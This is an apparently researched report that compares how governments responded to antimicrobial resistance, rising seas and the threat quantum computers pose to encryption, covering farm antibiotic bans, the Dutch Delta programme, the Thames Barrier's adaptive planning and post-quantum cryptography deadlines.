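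These estimates are weakest where the burden is probably greatest, because many poor countries have few laboratories and GRAM had to fill the gaps with models. But they suggest another reason for the weak response, which is that a government looking only at the total number of attributable deaths would not have seen an emergency. That number rose by only about 8% between 1990 and 2021, while the world's population grew by almost half, so the risk per person fell by more than a quarter. Vaccines and cleaner water prevented many infections, and deaths among children under five fell by more than half, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%.

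### What moved governments to restrict farm use?

Farmers began adding small doses of antibiotics to feed around 1950 because the drugs made animals grow slightly faster. Governments with access to much the same science restricted these "growth promoters" decades apart, which makes their decisions useful to compare.

| Place | Main step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Swann report (1969) led to limits on penicillin and tetracyclines in feed from 1971 | Resistant salmonella in calves and people, and proof that bacteria pass on resistance |
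| Sweden | Ban on all growth promoters, 1986 | A request from farmers worried about consumers' trust |
| Denmark | Bans on two drugs (1995 and 1998), then an end to all growth promoters by 1999 | Tests that found resistant bacteria in pigs and chickens |
| European Union | Bans on individual drugs from 1997, and on the rest in 2006 | Denmark's findings, and a deadline created when Sweden joined |
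| United States | Proposal in 1977, restrictions in 2017 | A lawsuit, and pressure from consumers and food companies |

Britain was the first to restrict some antibiotics on farms, but vets could still prescribe the restricted drugs, and total farm use was soon rising again.

Sweden and Denmark acted without a disaster. Danish scientists found that many farm animals carried bacteria resistant to vancomycin, a drug that hospitals reserved for some of their most dangerous infections. The likely cause was avoparcin, a related drug used as a growth promoter, and the Danish government banned it within months. Sweden's terms of EU membership let it keep its own ban on growth promoters only until the end of 1998, so the other member governments had to decide by then whether to make Sweden lift its ban or follow its example. In December 1998, they banned four more growth promoters across the EU.

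Denmark has the best records of what happened after the bans. The microbiologist Frank Aarestrup and colleagues found that, among samples of one common gut bacterium from chickens, the share resistant to avoparcin's drug family fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, the bacteria carried the genes for resistance to avoparcin and another drug, tylosin, together, so the share stayed near 20% until farmers also cut back on tylosin. Piglets had more diarrhoea after the ban, vets treated more of them, and the cost of raising a pig rose by about 1%. But between 1992 and 2008 Danish farmers halved their antibiotic use per kilogram of pig while raising production from 18.4 million to 27.1 million pigs a year. In Sweden, total antibiotic use in animals fell by about 55% in the thirteen years after its ban.

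In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to stop farmers from using penicillin and most tetracyclines as growth promoters. Congressional committees told it to wait for more research. In 1980 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that the danger to people was neither proven nor disproven. The FDA left the proposal pending until 2011, when it withdrew it. Scientists gathered evidence in the meantime, but nobody had decided what finding would be enough to act on.

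The FDA eventually asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion, and by January 2017 they all had. It also required a vet's approval to use these drugs in feed and water. Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by 43% between 2015 and 2017, then rose by 9% in 2018. Vets can still approve them to prevent disease in healthy animals, a gap like Britain's.

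In 2017 Karen Tang and colleagues reviewed studies for the WHO and found that restricting antibiotics in farm animals reduced resistance in the animals. The evidence that restrictions also benefited people was weaker and came mostly from those who worked with animals. In the 1970s the American government could reasonably have doubted that a ban was worth its cost. By the early 2000s Denmark had shown that the cost was small, so the last fifteen years of delay are much harder to justify.

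### Why do new antibiotics sell so little?

Restricting antibiotic use slows resistance, but doctors also need new drugs. To keep a new antibiotic effective, they should reserve it for infections that nothing else can treat. Its maker then sells very little while the patent lasts, and by the time resistance to older drugs has made the new one essential, other companies may be free to copy it.

The Californian company Achaogen is an example of this. Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth traced its accounts in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*. Achaogen spent fifteen years developing plazomicin, which can kill some bacteria that resist carbapenems, a group of last-line antibiotics. It raised $770 million, 26% from public grants and 71% from investors and lenders. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018, and by the end of the year Achaogen had sold $0.8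 million of it, or roughly 160 courses at the launch price of about $4,955 each. The company went bankrupt in April 2019, and an Indian firm bought the rights to plazomicin outside China for $4.65 million upfront.

Price was a problem as well as the number of patients. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, usually pays a hospital a fixed sum for each patient, which includes the cost of drugs. The new drug plazomicin cost about $945 a day and the old drug colistin $56, so using plazomicin could cost the hospital almost $900 more a day. Doctors used three new antibiotics of this kind in only 35% of the cases where researchers would have expected them.

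Some observers think the market worked properly, because Achaogen hadn't shown that plazomicin was much better than existing drugs. The FDA had approved it for complicated urinary infections but not for the carbapenem-resistant infections that Achaogen most wanted to treat, because the trial had enrolled too few patients. This objection has some force, since hospitals will pay for some new antibiotics. A rival drug for the same bacteria, ceftazidime-avibactam, sold $92.7 million in a year, according to CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019). But a second rival sold only $7.9 million, and Wells and colleagues note that most small companies that won approval for an antibiotic after 2010 went bankrupt or sold at a loss. Achaogen was trying to test and sell a drug for infections that were still rare in America, which was partly why it struggled to find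 trial patients.

### Paying for drugs that doctors hold in reserve

One solution is to pay for access to a drug instead of for each dose, and Britain has gone furthest in doing this. In July 2022 the NHS signed the first contracts that pay a fixed annual fee however much of a drug doctors use. They covered two antibiotics, ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol. Each contract was worth up to £10 million a year for up to ten years.

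A wider scheme will have £100 million a year (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*). The NHS invited bids in August 2024. In June 2026 the health minister Sharon Hodgson expected the contracts to be awarded that November (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). According to a government progress report published on 4 December, they will start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). That is eight years after the government promised to test the idea.

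Britain can't support the market for new antibiotics alone. Wells and colleagues cite an estimate that a new antibiotic must earn $350 million over ten years to break even, before its investors get anything back. A British contract for £10 million a year would cover a little over a third of that. Even so, Britain would be paying about twelve times its share if countries split the $350 million by size of economy. Every other country benefits if the drug stays on the market, whether or not that country pays.

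The American version is the PASTEUR Act, which would spend $6 billion on subscriptions, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2026). CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that the bill, first introduced in 2020, had never received a floor vote when members of Congress reintroduced it in February 2026. The House sent the new bill to committee that month, and senators introduced their own version in June. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

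The EU chose a way to reward antibiotic development that needs no yearly budget. A company that develops an important new antibiotic can earn a voucher that delays cheaper copies of a medicine by one year. It can use the voucher on one of its own medicines or sell it to another company. The medicine the voucher is used on must have had EU sales below €490 million in each of its first four years, and the scheme ends after five vouchers or fifteen years, whichever comes first, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transferable Exclusivity Voucher for priority antimicrobials under the EU Pharma Law Package* (2026). The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), and the voucher rules apply immediately.

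Health systems still pay for the voucher, because they must buy the other medicine at full price for an extra year. Critics object that this makes patients with unrelated illnesses wait longer for affordable drugs. The voucher also gives the developer only a single payment. Achaogen was spending over $60 million a year to operate, so a voucher that sold for $200 million would have kept it going for about three years, but Wells and colleagues note that building a market for a new antibiotic can take ten. The EU law also lets member states buy antibiotics by subscription, which would suit small companies better if enough countries did it.

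### Plans without money

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on resistance that aims to cut associated deaths by 10% by 2030, or about half a million from the 4.95 million estimated for 2019. GRAM's uncertainty range for 2019 was 3.6 million to 6.6 million, so it may be hard to tell whether the world has met the target. The declaration also seeks $100 million to help countries fund their plans, whereas Britain alone spent more than £560 million on its programme in four years. An early draft called for a 30% cut in antimicrobial use in farming, but the final text only asks countries to "meaningfully reduce" it. By October 2026 action was "lagging far behind" these commitments, according to *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026).

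Most countries now have a plan to address antimicrobial resistance. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) counts 173, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say they have both the necessary funding and full implementation. The true share may be lower, because governments assess themselves. Only 36% have a national laboratory equipped to test for selected bacteria and fungi, so many can't measure the problem well.

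In 2023 about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant to antibiotics. The share among all infections is lower if doctors mostly test patients whose first treatment has failed. But resistance also rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations that the WHO monitors, CIDRAP reports.

Rich countries with funded programmes are struggling too. The EU aimed to cut infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, by 5% between 2019 and 2030. By 2025 they had risen by 72%, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee found that the government had made progress in cutting antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. Farmers could give up growth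 promoters at little cost, whereas a doctor who withholds an antibiotic may put a patient at risk.

Governments also face no penalty for missing these targets and can replace them with easier ones. The committee found that Britain's targets for 2024 to 2029 are less ambitious than its previous ones. By contrast, EU governments had to choose a common rule by a set date when Sweden's exemption was due to expire in 1998.

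## What made governments build defences against rising seas?

The damage from decades of rising seas can come in a single night, whereas drug resistance kills people a few at a time. In most of the best-known cases, a government built sea defences because a flood had just killed people. The main exception is the Dutch, who set up a new programme of defences after a committee's report in 2008, 55 years after their last great coastal flood.

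### How a slow rise becomes a sudden flood

The sea around Britain has risen about 20 cm since 1901, and two-thirds of that rise came in the last three decades, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2026). Almost nobody notices a few millimetres a year until a storm comes, and how high the water then gets depends on chance. If Storm Éowyn had struck a week later in January 2025, when tides were at their highest, the sea at Heysham in Lancashire would have reached a level expected once in 300 years.

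A small rise in sea level matters because moderately high floods are much more common than extreme ones. Suppose floods top a town's sea wall once a century and come within 50 cm of the top once a decade. If the sea rose by 50 cm, water would come over the wall about once a decade. If the same pattern holds for lower floods, a rise of one metre would bring water over the wall about once a year.

*Coastal flood implications of 1.5°C, 2.0°C, and 2.5°C temperature stabilization targets* (2017) measures this effect with an "amplification factor", AF = E[N(z − δ)] / N(z). N(z) is the expected number of floods a year that reach height z, δ is the rise in sea level, and E is the average over possible rises. In the imaginary town, the factor is 10 for a rise of 50 cm and 100 for a metre. If the sea is equally likely to rise by a metre or not at all, the factor is about 50, five times the factor for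 the average rise of 50 cm.

In 2017, Andra Garner and colleagues combined simulated hurricanes with sea-level projections for New York. They found that a 2.25-metre flood came about once in 25 years between 1970 and 2005, and expected one about every five years by 2030–2045. This raises the chance of at least one such flood in a decade from about 34% to 89%. They found little change in the storm surges themselves, so the higher sea causes nearly all of the increase. Whether more of these floods do damage depends on what the city builds.

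Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report projected a likely global average rise by 2100 of 0.28–0.55 metres with very low emissions and 0.63–1.01 metres with very high ones. Scientists at the Met Office and the University of Bristol projected a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, which would expose at least half a million more people to coastal flooding, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). They projected 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300, but more than 15 metres in a "reasonable worst-case scenario" where ice sheets become unstable.

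### The flood of 1953

In the 1930s, the Dutch engineer Johan van Veen began warning of a disastrous flood. After water broke through dikes in 1943, officials at the public works ministry said most dikes would be too weak to withstand high tides, according to EBSCO. But the war, and then rebuilding, took priority. Many people also felt safe because the dikes stood half a metre above the highest known flood, although statistical work had already suggested that much higher floods were possible.

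In late January 1953, Van Veen submitted a plan to close off the sea inlets of the south-west. A few days later, on the night of 31 January, a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes in more than 400 places. The flood damaged 47,000 buildings and forced 72,000 people to leave their homes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). It killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and more than 300 in England.

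The Dutch government quickly adopted van Veen's ideas, as Canon van Nederland's *The great flood* recounts. The resulting dams and barriers, known as the Delta Works, took decades to finish. The first storm barrier opened in 1958 and the last, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, in 1997.

Dutch leaders had a good excuse for some of the delay, because the country was recovering from occupation and couldn't pay for everything at once. But they weren't waiting for more information, since their own engineers had already told them the dikes were inadequate. Because of Van Veen's work, the government already had a design to build from after the flood.

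The 1953 storm also led to London's Thames Barrier. A government committee recommended a barrier in 1954, but large ships still had to reach the docks upstream, and engineers struggled to design gates wide enough. The problem eased as shipping moved downriver. The barrier began working in 1982, 29 years after the flood.

### Venice, New Orleans and New York

On 4 November 1966 the sea rose 1.94 metres above Venice's reference level and flooded almost the whole city. Parliament passed a law to protect Venice in 1973, but builders didn't start work on a flood barrier, called MOSE, until 2003. Politicians and scientists argued for decades about its cost and its effect on the lagoon, and a corruption scandal in 2014 slowed the project further. In November 2019, with the barrier still unfinished, Venice had its worst flood since 1966. MOSE first held back a high tide in October 2020.

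New Orleans had an unusually specific warning before Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004, officials spent several days rehearsing their response to an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded the city and forced a million people to evacuate. They hadn't finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck in August 2005. Keeping the water out depended on stronger defences, which Congress had authorised in 1965 after Hurricane Betsy, but the Army Corps of Engineers still hadn't finished them forty years later. Some of the completed floodwalls also collapsed before water reached the top, because the Corps had misjudged the soil beneath them.

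After Katrina, Congress provided about $14.5 billion, and the Corps completed most of the new system by 2011. The Corps could move quickly because it had most of the money early, often built along existing levee lines, and used a shortened environmental review. The new system protects against a flood with a 1% chance in any year, a much lower standard than London's, which covers a flood with a 0.1% chance.

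New York's scientists and engineers had discussed storm barriers for years before Hurricane Sandy flooded the city in October 2012. The following June, the mayor published a plan costing about $20 billion. Workers began the largest local project, a line of walls, gates and raised parkland along Manhattan's East Side, in 2020 and were still building it in 2025. In 2022 the Army Corps proposed a much larger regional system, estimated to cost $52.6 billion.

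| Place | Earlier warning | Trigger | Time from trigger to protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Van Veen's reports from the 1930s | 1953 flood | 5 years for the first barrier, 44 for the last |
| London | A flood that killed 14 people in 1928 | 1953 flood | 29 years |
| Venice | Frequent smaller floods | 1966 flood | 54 years |
| New Orleans | Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the Pam exercise in 2004 | Katrina, 2005 | About 6 years for most of the system |
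| New York | Scientists' warnings in the 2000s | Sandy, 2012 | Main East Side project unfinished after 12 years |
| Netherlands, second programme | Projections of faster sea-level rise | 2008 committee report | New dike standard due by 2050 |

The table includes only places that decided to build, so it can't show how often a flood leads to new defences. But even among these places, a flood didn't guarantee quick protection. Where governments had to settle disputes over shipping, the environment or money, this often took longer than building the defences.

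### The Dutch programme that didn't wait for a flood

In 2007 the Dutch government asked a committee led by Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, how to protect the country over the next century. The committee advised planners in 2008 to allow for a sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100. It also recommended a law, a dedicated fund and an official to keep the work moving.

The Dutch government accepted the main proposals without a new coastal disaster at home forcing it to act, though other emergencies had helped. High rivers had led to the evacuation of about 250,000 Dutch people in 1995, and Hurricane Katrina had shown what could happen to a rich city below sea level.

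The Delta Act, which took effect on 1 January 2012, created the Delta Fund to pay for national water projects and gave the Delta Commissioner a legal role. Each year the commissioner proposes measures for flood safety, fresh water and land use, and the Water Act requires the minister to send the proposal to parliament. The minister did so by letter in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2025). The proposal arrives on the day the government presents its budget, when members of parliament are deciding what to pay for.

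Every six years the commissioner also reviews the main decisions and regional strategies. A Signal Group of specialists from the weather service, research institutes and other public bodies looks for new findings that might require a change. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, the group's warning that sea-level rise might be accelerating led the minister to launch a research programme in 2019. The programme ended in June 2026. Its researchers tied their findings to water levels instead of dates, so a new climate forecast affects only how soon the country will need each measure, as Dutch parliamentary papers published by Officiële Bekendmakingen explain.

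These arrangements address several common causes of delay. The commissioner is responsible for the warning and must repeat it every year, even if there hasn't been a flood. The fund gives engineers some confidence that work lasting longer than one government will still be funded. But the commissioner can't order anyone to spend, and parliament can still change the fund's budget.

The Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* already shows a shortfall, with an expected budget to 2050 of €27.4 billion and a need of €30.8 billion. The Dutch government had set aside €12.6 billion for strengthening dikes alone, but in 2023 it raised its estimate of the cost to between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion (NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023)). Ministers have since told parliament that the dikes are on schedule to meet the new safety standard by 2050.

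In September 2026 the current commissioner, Co Verdaas, said the Netherlands should at least double its spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing, from about 1% of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to 2%. He also said preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier should start now, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Ministers don't have to agree, and a water commissioner can be expected to ask for more money. Still, the Dutch are discussing replacing a barrier that works, and they began doing so without a flood.

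### How London's adaptive plan works

London also planned ahead without a new disaster. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan is adaptive, meaning it sets in advance which measured changes will trigger which next steps. It assumed that the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100, but engineers could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

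Downstream of the Thames Barrier, high river walls have to hold back storm tides. The walls upstream are lower and hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the barrier when it expects water to overtop them. The agency has to close the barrier more often as the sea rises. If it closed the barrier more than about 50 times a year on average, staff wouldn't have enough time to maintain the gates. If owners raise the upstream walls, the agency can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often.

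Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds. Heights are in metres above Ordnance Datum, the reference level on British maps. The water has a 0.1% chance of reaching a "1-in-1,000 level" in any year.

| Measurement | Threshold | Work to finish first | Deadline set in 2012 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000 level at Southend | 5.24 m | Raise downstream walls by 0.3–0.6 m | 2040 | 2040 |
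| Average barrier closures a year | 50 | Raise upstream walls by about 0.5 m | 2065 | 2050 |
| 1-in-1,000 level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Average barrier closures a year, under the new closure rules | 50 | Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency decides when to start work by forecasting when the water will reach a threshold and subtracting the lead time. For example, it expects the present Thames Barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070 and allows about thirty years for approval, design and construction, so it must choose a replacement by 2040. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, from upgrading the existing gates to building a new barrier downstream. The agency expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120,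 because it may eventually have to close the gates on every high tide.

Waiting to choose a design has option value because the best one depends on how fast the sea rises. But the agency has to keep the options open in the meantime. Land beside the estuary is scarce, so the agency plans to secure sites for a new barrier by 2050, including some it may never use.

### What the reviews changed

The agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of barrier closures. It updates the whole plan every ten years. When forecasts change, it moves the deadlines without changing the heights.

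The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911. The agency switched to planning for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. It also found that 97.5% of the walls and banks were in the required condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier, and that they might be wearing out faster than expected.

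The number of closures was a less clear signal. The agency closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because of high river flows, but no more than 24 times in any other year up to 2020. Closures varied so much from year to year that the agency couldn't detect a statistically significant upward trend. If it had waited for the measured average to approach 50, it would probably have left too little time to raise the walls.

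Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a simulation that combines sea-level rise with tidal cycles, storm surges and the accuracy of forecasts. Its results led the Environment Agency to bring forward the deadline for the upstream walls by 15 years. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that it also moved the decision on a new barrier from 2050 to 2040. The date when London would need the barrier hadn't changed, but the agency now allowed more time for planning and approval.

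In August 2026 senior Environment Agency officials told the *Financial Times* that London might need a replacement for the Thames Barrier between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that construction could take up to 30 years and that the officials put the cost at £20 billion or more. If construction takes the full 30 years, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision in 2020. The newspaper also reported that the barrier could be closing 50 times a year by 2035, fifteen years before the current deadline for raising the upstream walls.

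The agency hasn't officially adopted these dates. Its flood director, Caroline Douglass, said only that it was "actively assessing options", including replacing the barrier, according to Greenwich Wire (2026). If the officials are right, the plan worked as intended, because it revealed the problem decades before the barrier fails. But the agency still has to bring the decision forward again.

The agency also can't carry out the plan alone. Other organisations and landowners maintain 88% of the estuary's fixed defences, by number, and outside London the agency has no express power to make them do the work. The plan has no fund like the Dutch one. The agency aimed to develop an investment strategy by 2025, and in August 2026 it was still "exploring options for funding" the upgrades.

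### Insurers, lenders and house prices

Home insurance policies usually last a year, so insurers may not notice a rising sea before governments do, even though they lose money on floods. An insurer can charge for this year's risk and stop offering cover when the risk grows too large. The owner, however, may have a thirty-year mortgage, and the city may need thirty years to build a barrier.

In the United States, insurers are already avoiding some risky places. A Treasury report in January 2025 found that between 2018 and 2022 insurers declined to renew policies about 80% more often in the fifth of postcodes with the highest expected losses from climate-related disasters than in the fifth with the lowest. The next month Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told senators that banks and insurers were pulling out of coastal and fire-prone areas. He expected people in some regions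 to be unable to get a mortgage in 10 or 15 years.

This is weak evidence about the sea in particular, because the Treasury's figures also cover wildfires, hail and wind, and standard American home insurance excludes floods. Most flood cover comes from a federal programme, and many owners drop that cover a few years after a flood. Homebuyers on exposed coasts therefore depend on Congress as well as insurers. The programme couldn't sell new policies for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had let its authority lapse.

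Insurers also return to markets they have left. Florida's state-backed insurer of last resort had about 1.4 million policies in 2023 but fewer than 800,000 by late 2025, as private companies took over many of its customers. In 2022 Florida had made it harder to sue insurers, while sea levels had not fallen, which suggests that legal costs had driven many of them away.

Studies of house prices also disagree about whether buyers take rising seas into account. Asaf Bernstein and colleagues found in 2019 that American homes exposed to sea-level rise sold for about 7% less than similar homes at the same distance from the beach. In 2020, Justin Murfin and Matthew Spiegel compared places where the land was sinking or rising at different rates and found no significant effect on prices. If buyers ignore the risk, owners have less reason to demand a sea wall.

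In Britain a scheme called Flood Re keeps cover affordable by taking on the flood risk of many exposed homes, but it is due to end in 2039. Insurers should then charge each home for its full risk. On the dates given to the *Financial Times*, London could not have a new barrier until at least eleven years after that. Rosanes notes that insurers still price London cover as if the barrier will work. Higher premiums might push ministers to decide sooner, but a thirty-year project started in 2039 would not be finished by 2060.

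### Who pays for the next defences?

The gap between needs and spending is much wider in poorer countries. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to climate change, including heat and drought as well as rising seas. In 2023 they received $26 billion in international public funding for adaptation. Some countries will pay for part of the work themselves, but few have anything like the Delta Fund.

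Rich countries could afford their defences more easily. A new £20 billion Thames Barrier would cost about 6% of the value of the homes that the estuary's defences protect, which are worth £321 billion. Spread over thirty years, the cost would be roughly £670 million a year, but no one has yet agreed to pay it.

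## Why was the move to quantum-safe encryption slow, and what sped it up?

Most of the governments that built sea defences had just suffered a flood. By contrast, governments and large companies have started to replace everyday encryption even though nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer breaking it. They took decades to begin, then brought their deadlines forward several times in 2026.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

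Two people who share a secret key can encrypt messages to each other. A shopper and an online shop that have never met share no key, so their computers use public-key cryptography to agree on one. In the simplest version, the shop publishes one key and keeps a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Private keys can also make digital signatures, which prove that a web page or software update came from the right company.

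Public-key systems rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes longer. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, commonly uses numbers of 617 digits, which no published method can factor on ordinary computers in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation that is also hard to reverse, and it uses much shorter keys.

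In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve both problems. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern is four steps long. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. With a 617-digit number, an ordinary computer would never reach the end of the pattern, but a large enough quantum computer could find its length quickly.

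Attackers can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it, which security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American government communications, said in a December 2026 release that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an attacker already holds, so delay can do irreversible harm years before such a computer exists. Forging a signature, however, requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

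### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the surveys of quantum experts, proposed a short test for the timing problem. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. The last message sent with the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

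Suppose an organisation needs eight years to replace its encryption, and an attacker is recording its traffic:

| Data | Must stay secret for | Exposed if the attack comes in 15 years | Exposed if it comes in 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card details | 3 years | Nothing | The last 2 years of traffic before the switch |
| Business plans | 10 years | The last 3 years before the switch | All 8 years before the switch, and the past year |
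| Medical records | 30 years | All 8 years before the switch, and the past 15 | All 8 years before the switch, and the past 21 |

In either case, the hospital has already lost some of its secrets. It can't shorten x, but it can still protect later records by moving faster, which shortens y.

Unlike the year-2000 deadline, the date when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption is uncertain. Based on the averaged answers in Mosca and Piani's 2025 survey, an organisation had a better than even chance of exposing some data if the time it needed to switch encryption and the time its data had to stay secret added up to fifteen years.

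For most signatures x is close to zero, so the organisation only has to finish the move before the machine exists. But a car or satellite may rely for twenty years on a built-in key that nobody can change. The equipment's remaining working life then takes the place of x.

### How long replacement takes

The history of SHA-1 suggests that eight years is not a pessimistic guess for y. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Computers sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so anyone who can make two files with the same fingerprint can get a signature on a harmless one and attach it to a harmful one.

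In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to find two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash using about 2,000 times less work than the designers had intended. The attack was still impractical, but it was a clear warning. A stronger replacement, SHA-2, had been available for several years. Yet in early 2014 more than 90% of the certificates that prove websites' identities still used SHA-1.

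The delay ended when Microsoft and Google announced that their browsers would stop trusting SHA-1 certificates, and an industry rule barred companies from issuing new ones starting in January 2016. Google's Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017. The next month, researchers from Google and a Dutch institute published two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The web had moved away from SHA-1 only weeks earlier, twelve years after the warning. Other systems are slower, and the American government does not plan to stop using SHA-1 completely until the end of 2030.

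The move to SHA-2 was fairly easy because it did the same job as its predecessor in almost the same way. Post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist quantum computers, needs larger keys and signatures and often changes how two computers set up a connection.

### Waiting for a standard

For twenty years after Shor's discovery, organisations had little they could sensibly buy. Quantum computers were tiny, and cryptographers hadn't agreed on a replacement for the vulnerable encryption. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant algorithms. It advised suppliers that hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, since they would soon have to switch again.

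The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose encryption standards are followed by companies around the world, opened a public competition for quantum-safe algorithms in December 2016. It accepted 69 proposals, and cryptographers spent several years trying to break them. NIST chose its main winners in 2022 and finalised the standards in August 2024. Control Institute's *Post-Quantum Crypto* describes the two most important standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard with only an awkward description of the grid.

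The competition gave organisations good reason to wait. In 2022 researchers broke two candidates that had survived for years. Breaking Rainbow took a weekend on a laptop, and breaking SIKE took about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had replaced its old encryption with SIKE would have become less safe.

But much of the work didn't depend on who won. Organisations could have listed where they used public-key cryptography and made it easier to change. They could also have combined an experimental method with the old one, so that an attacker would have to break both, as Google tried with some Chrome users in 2016. Few did either. The American government didn't set a target until May 2022, when President Joe Biden asked agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated this would cost about $7.1 billion, excluding national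 security systems.

### Lower estimates and earlier deadlines

Officials who set the 2035 target assumed that a code-breaking quantum computer was a long way off. Researchers judge how far off it is by how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, it would need. Qubits make frequent errors, so the machine must combine many of them to make each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of RSA would take 20 million error-prone qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, cut the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same quality of hardware, so the reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods.

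In March 2026 Google announced a much faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. It kept the algorithm secret but published a mathematical proof that it had one. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, reports that on the same day the company Oratomic estimated that a quantum computer made of neutral atoms could break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, with only 10,000 qubits.

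The estimate could fall so far because improvements multiply. In older designs, each reliable qubit needs about 1,000 noisy ones. In Oratomic's design it needs three or four, because the atoms can move and so interact with more of each other. A calculation that needs 2,500 reliable qubits would take 2.5 million noisy ones in the older designs and 10,000 in Oratomic's. A faster algorithm reduces the work further.

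These estimates are theoretical, and no one has yet shown that any design works at the necessary scale. Google and Cloudflare also sell security services, so they gain if customers worry. But Google builds quantum computers itself, and both companies imposed the new deadlines on their own engineers.

| Announced | By whom | Target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | US government | Remove as much risk as feasible by 2035 |
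| March 2026 | Google | Finish in 2029 |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare | Finish in 2029, including signatures |
| June 2026 | US government | Most important systems by the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys, and 2031 for signatures |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish in the first half of 2027 |

In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, Google explained its date by pointing to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the quantum computer needed to break current encryption. It also gave digital signatures higher priority. Cloudflare took this as a sign that Google was worried such a machine could exist as early as 2030.

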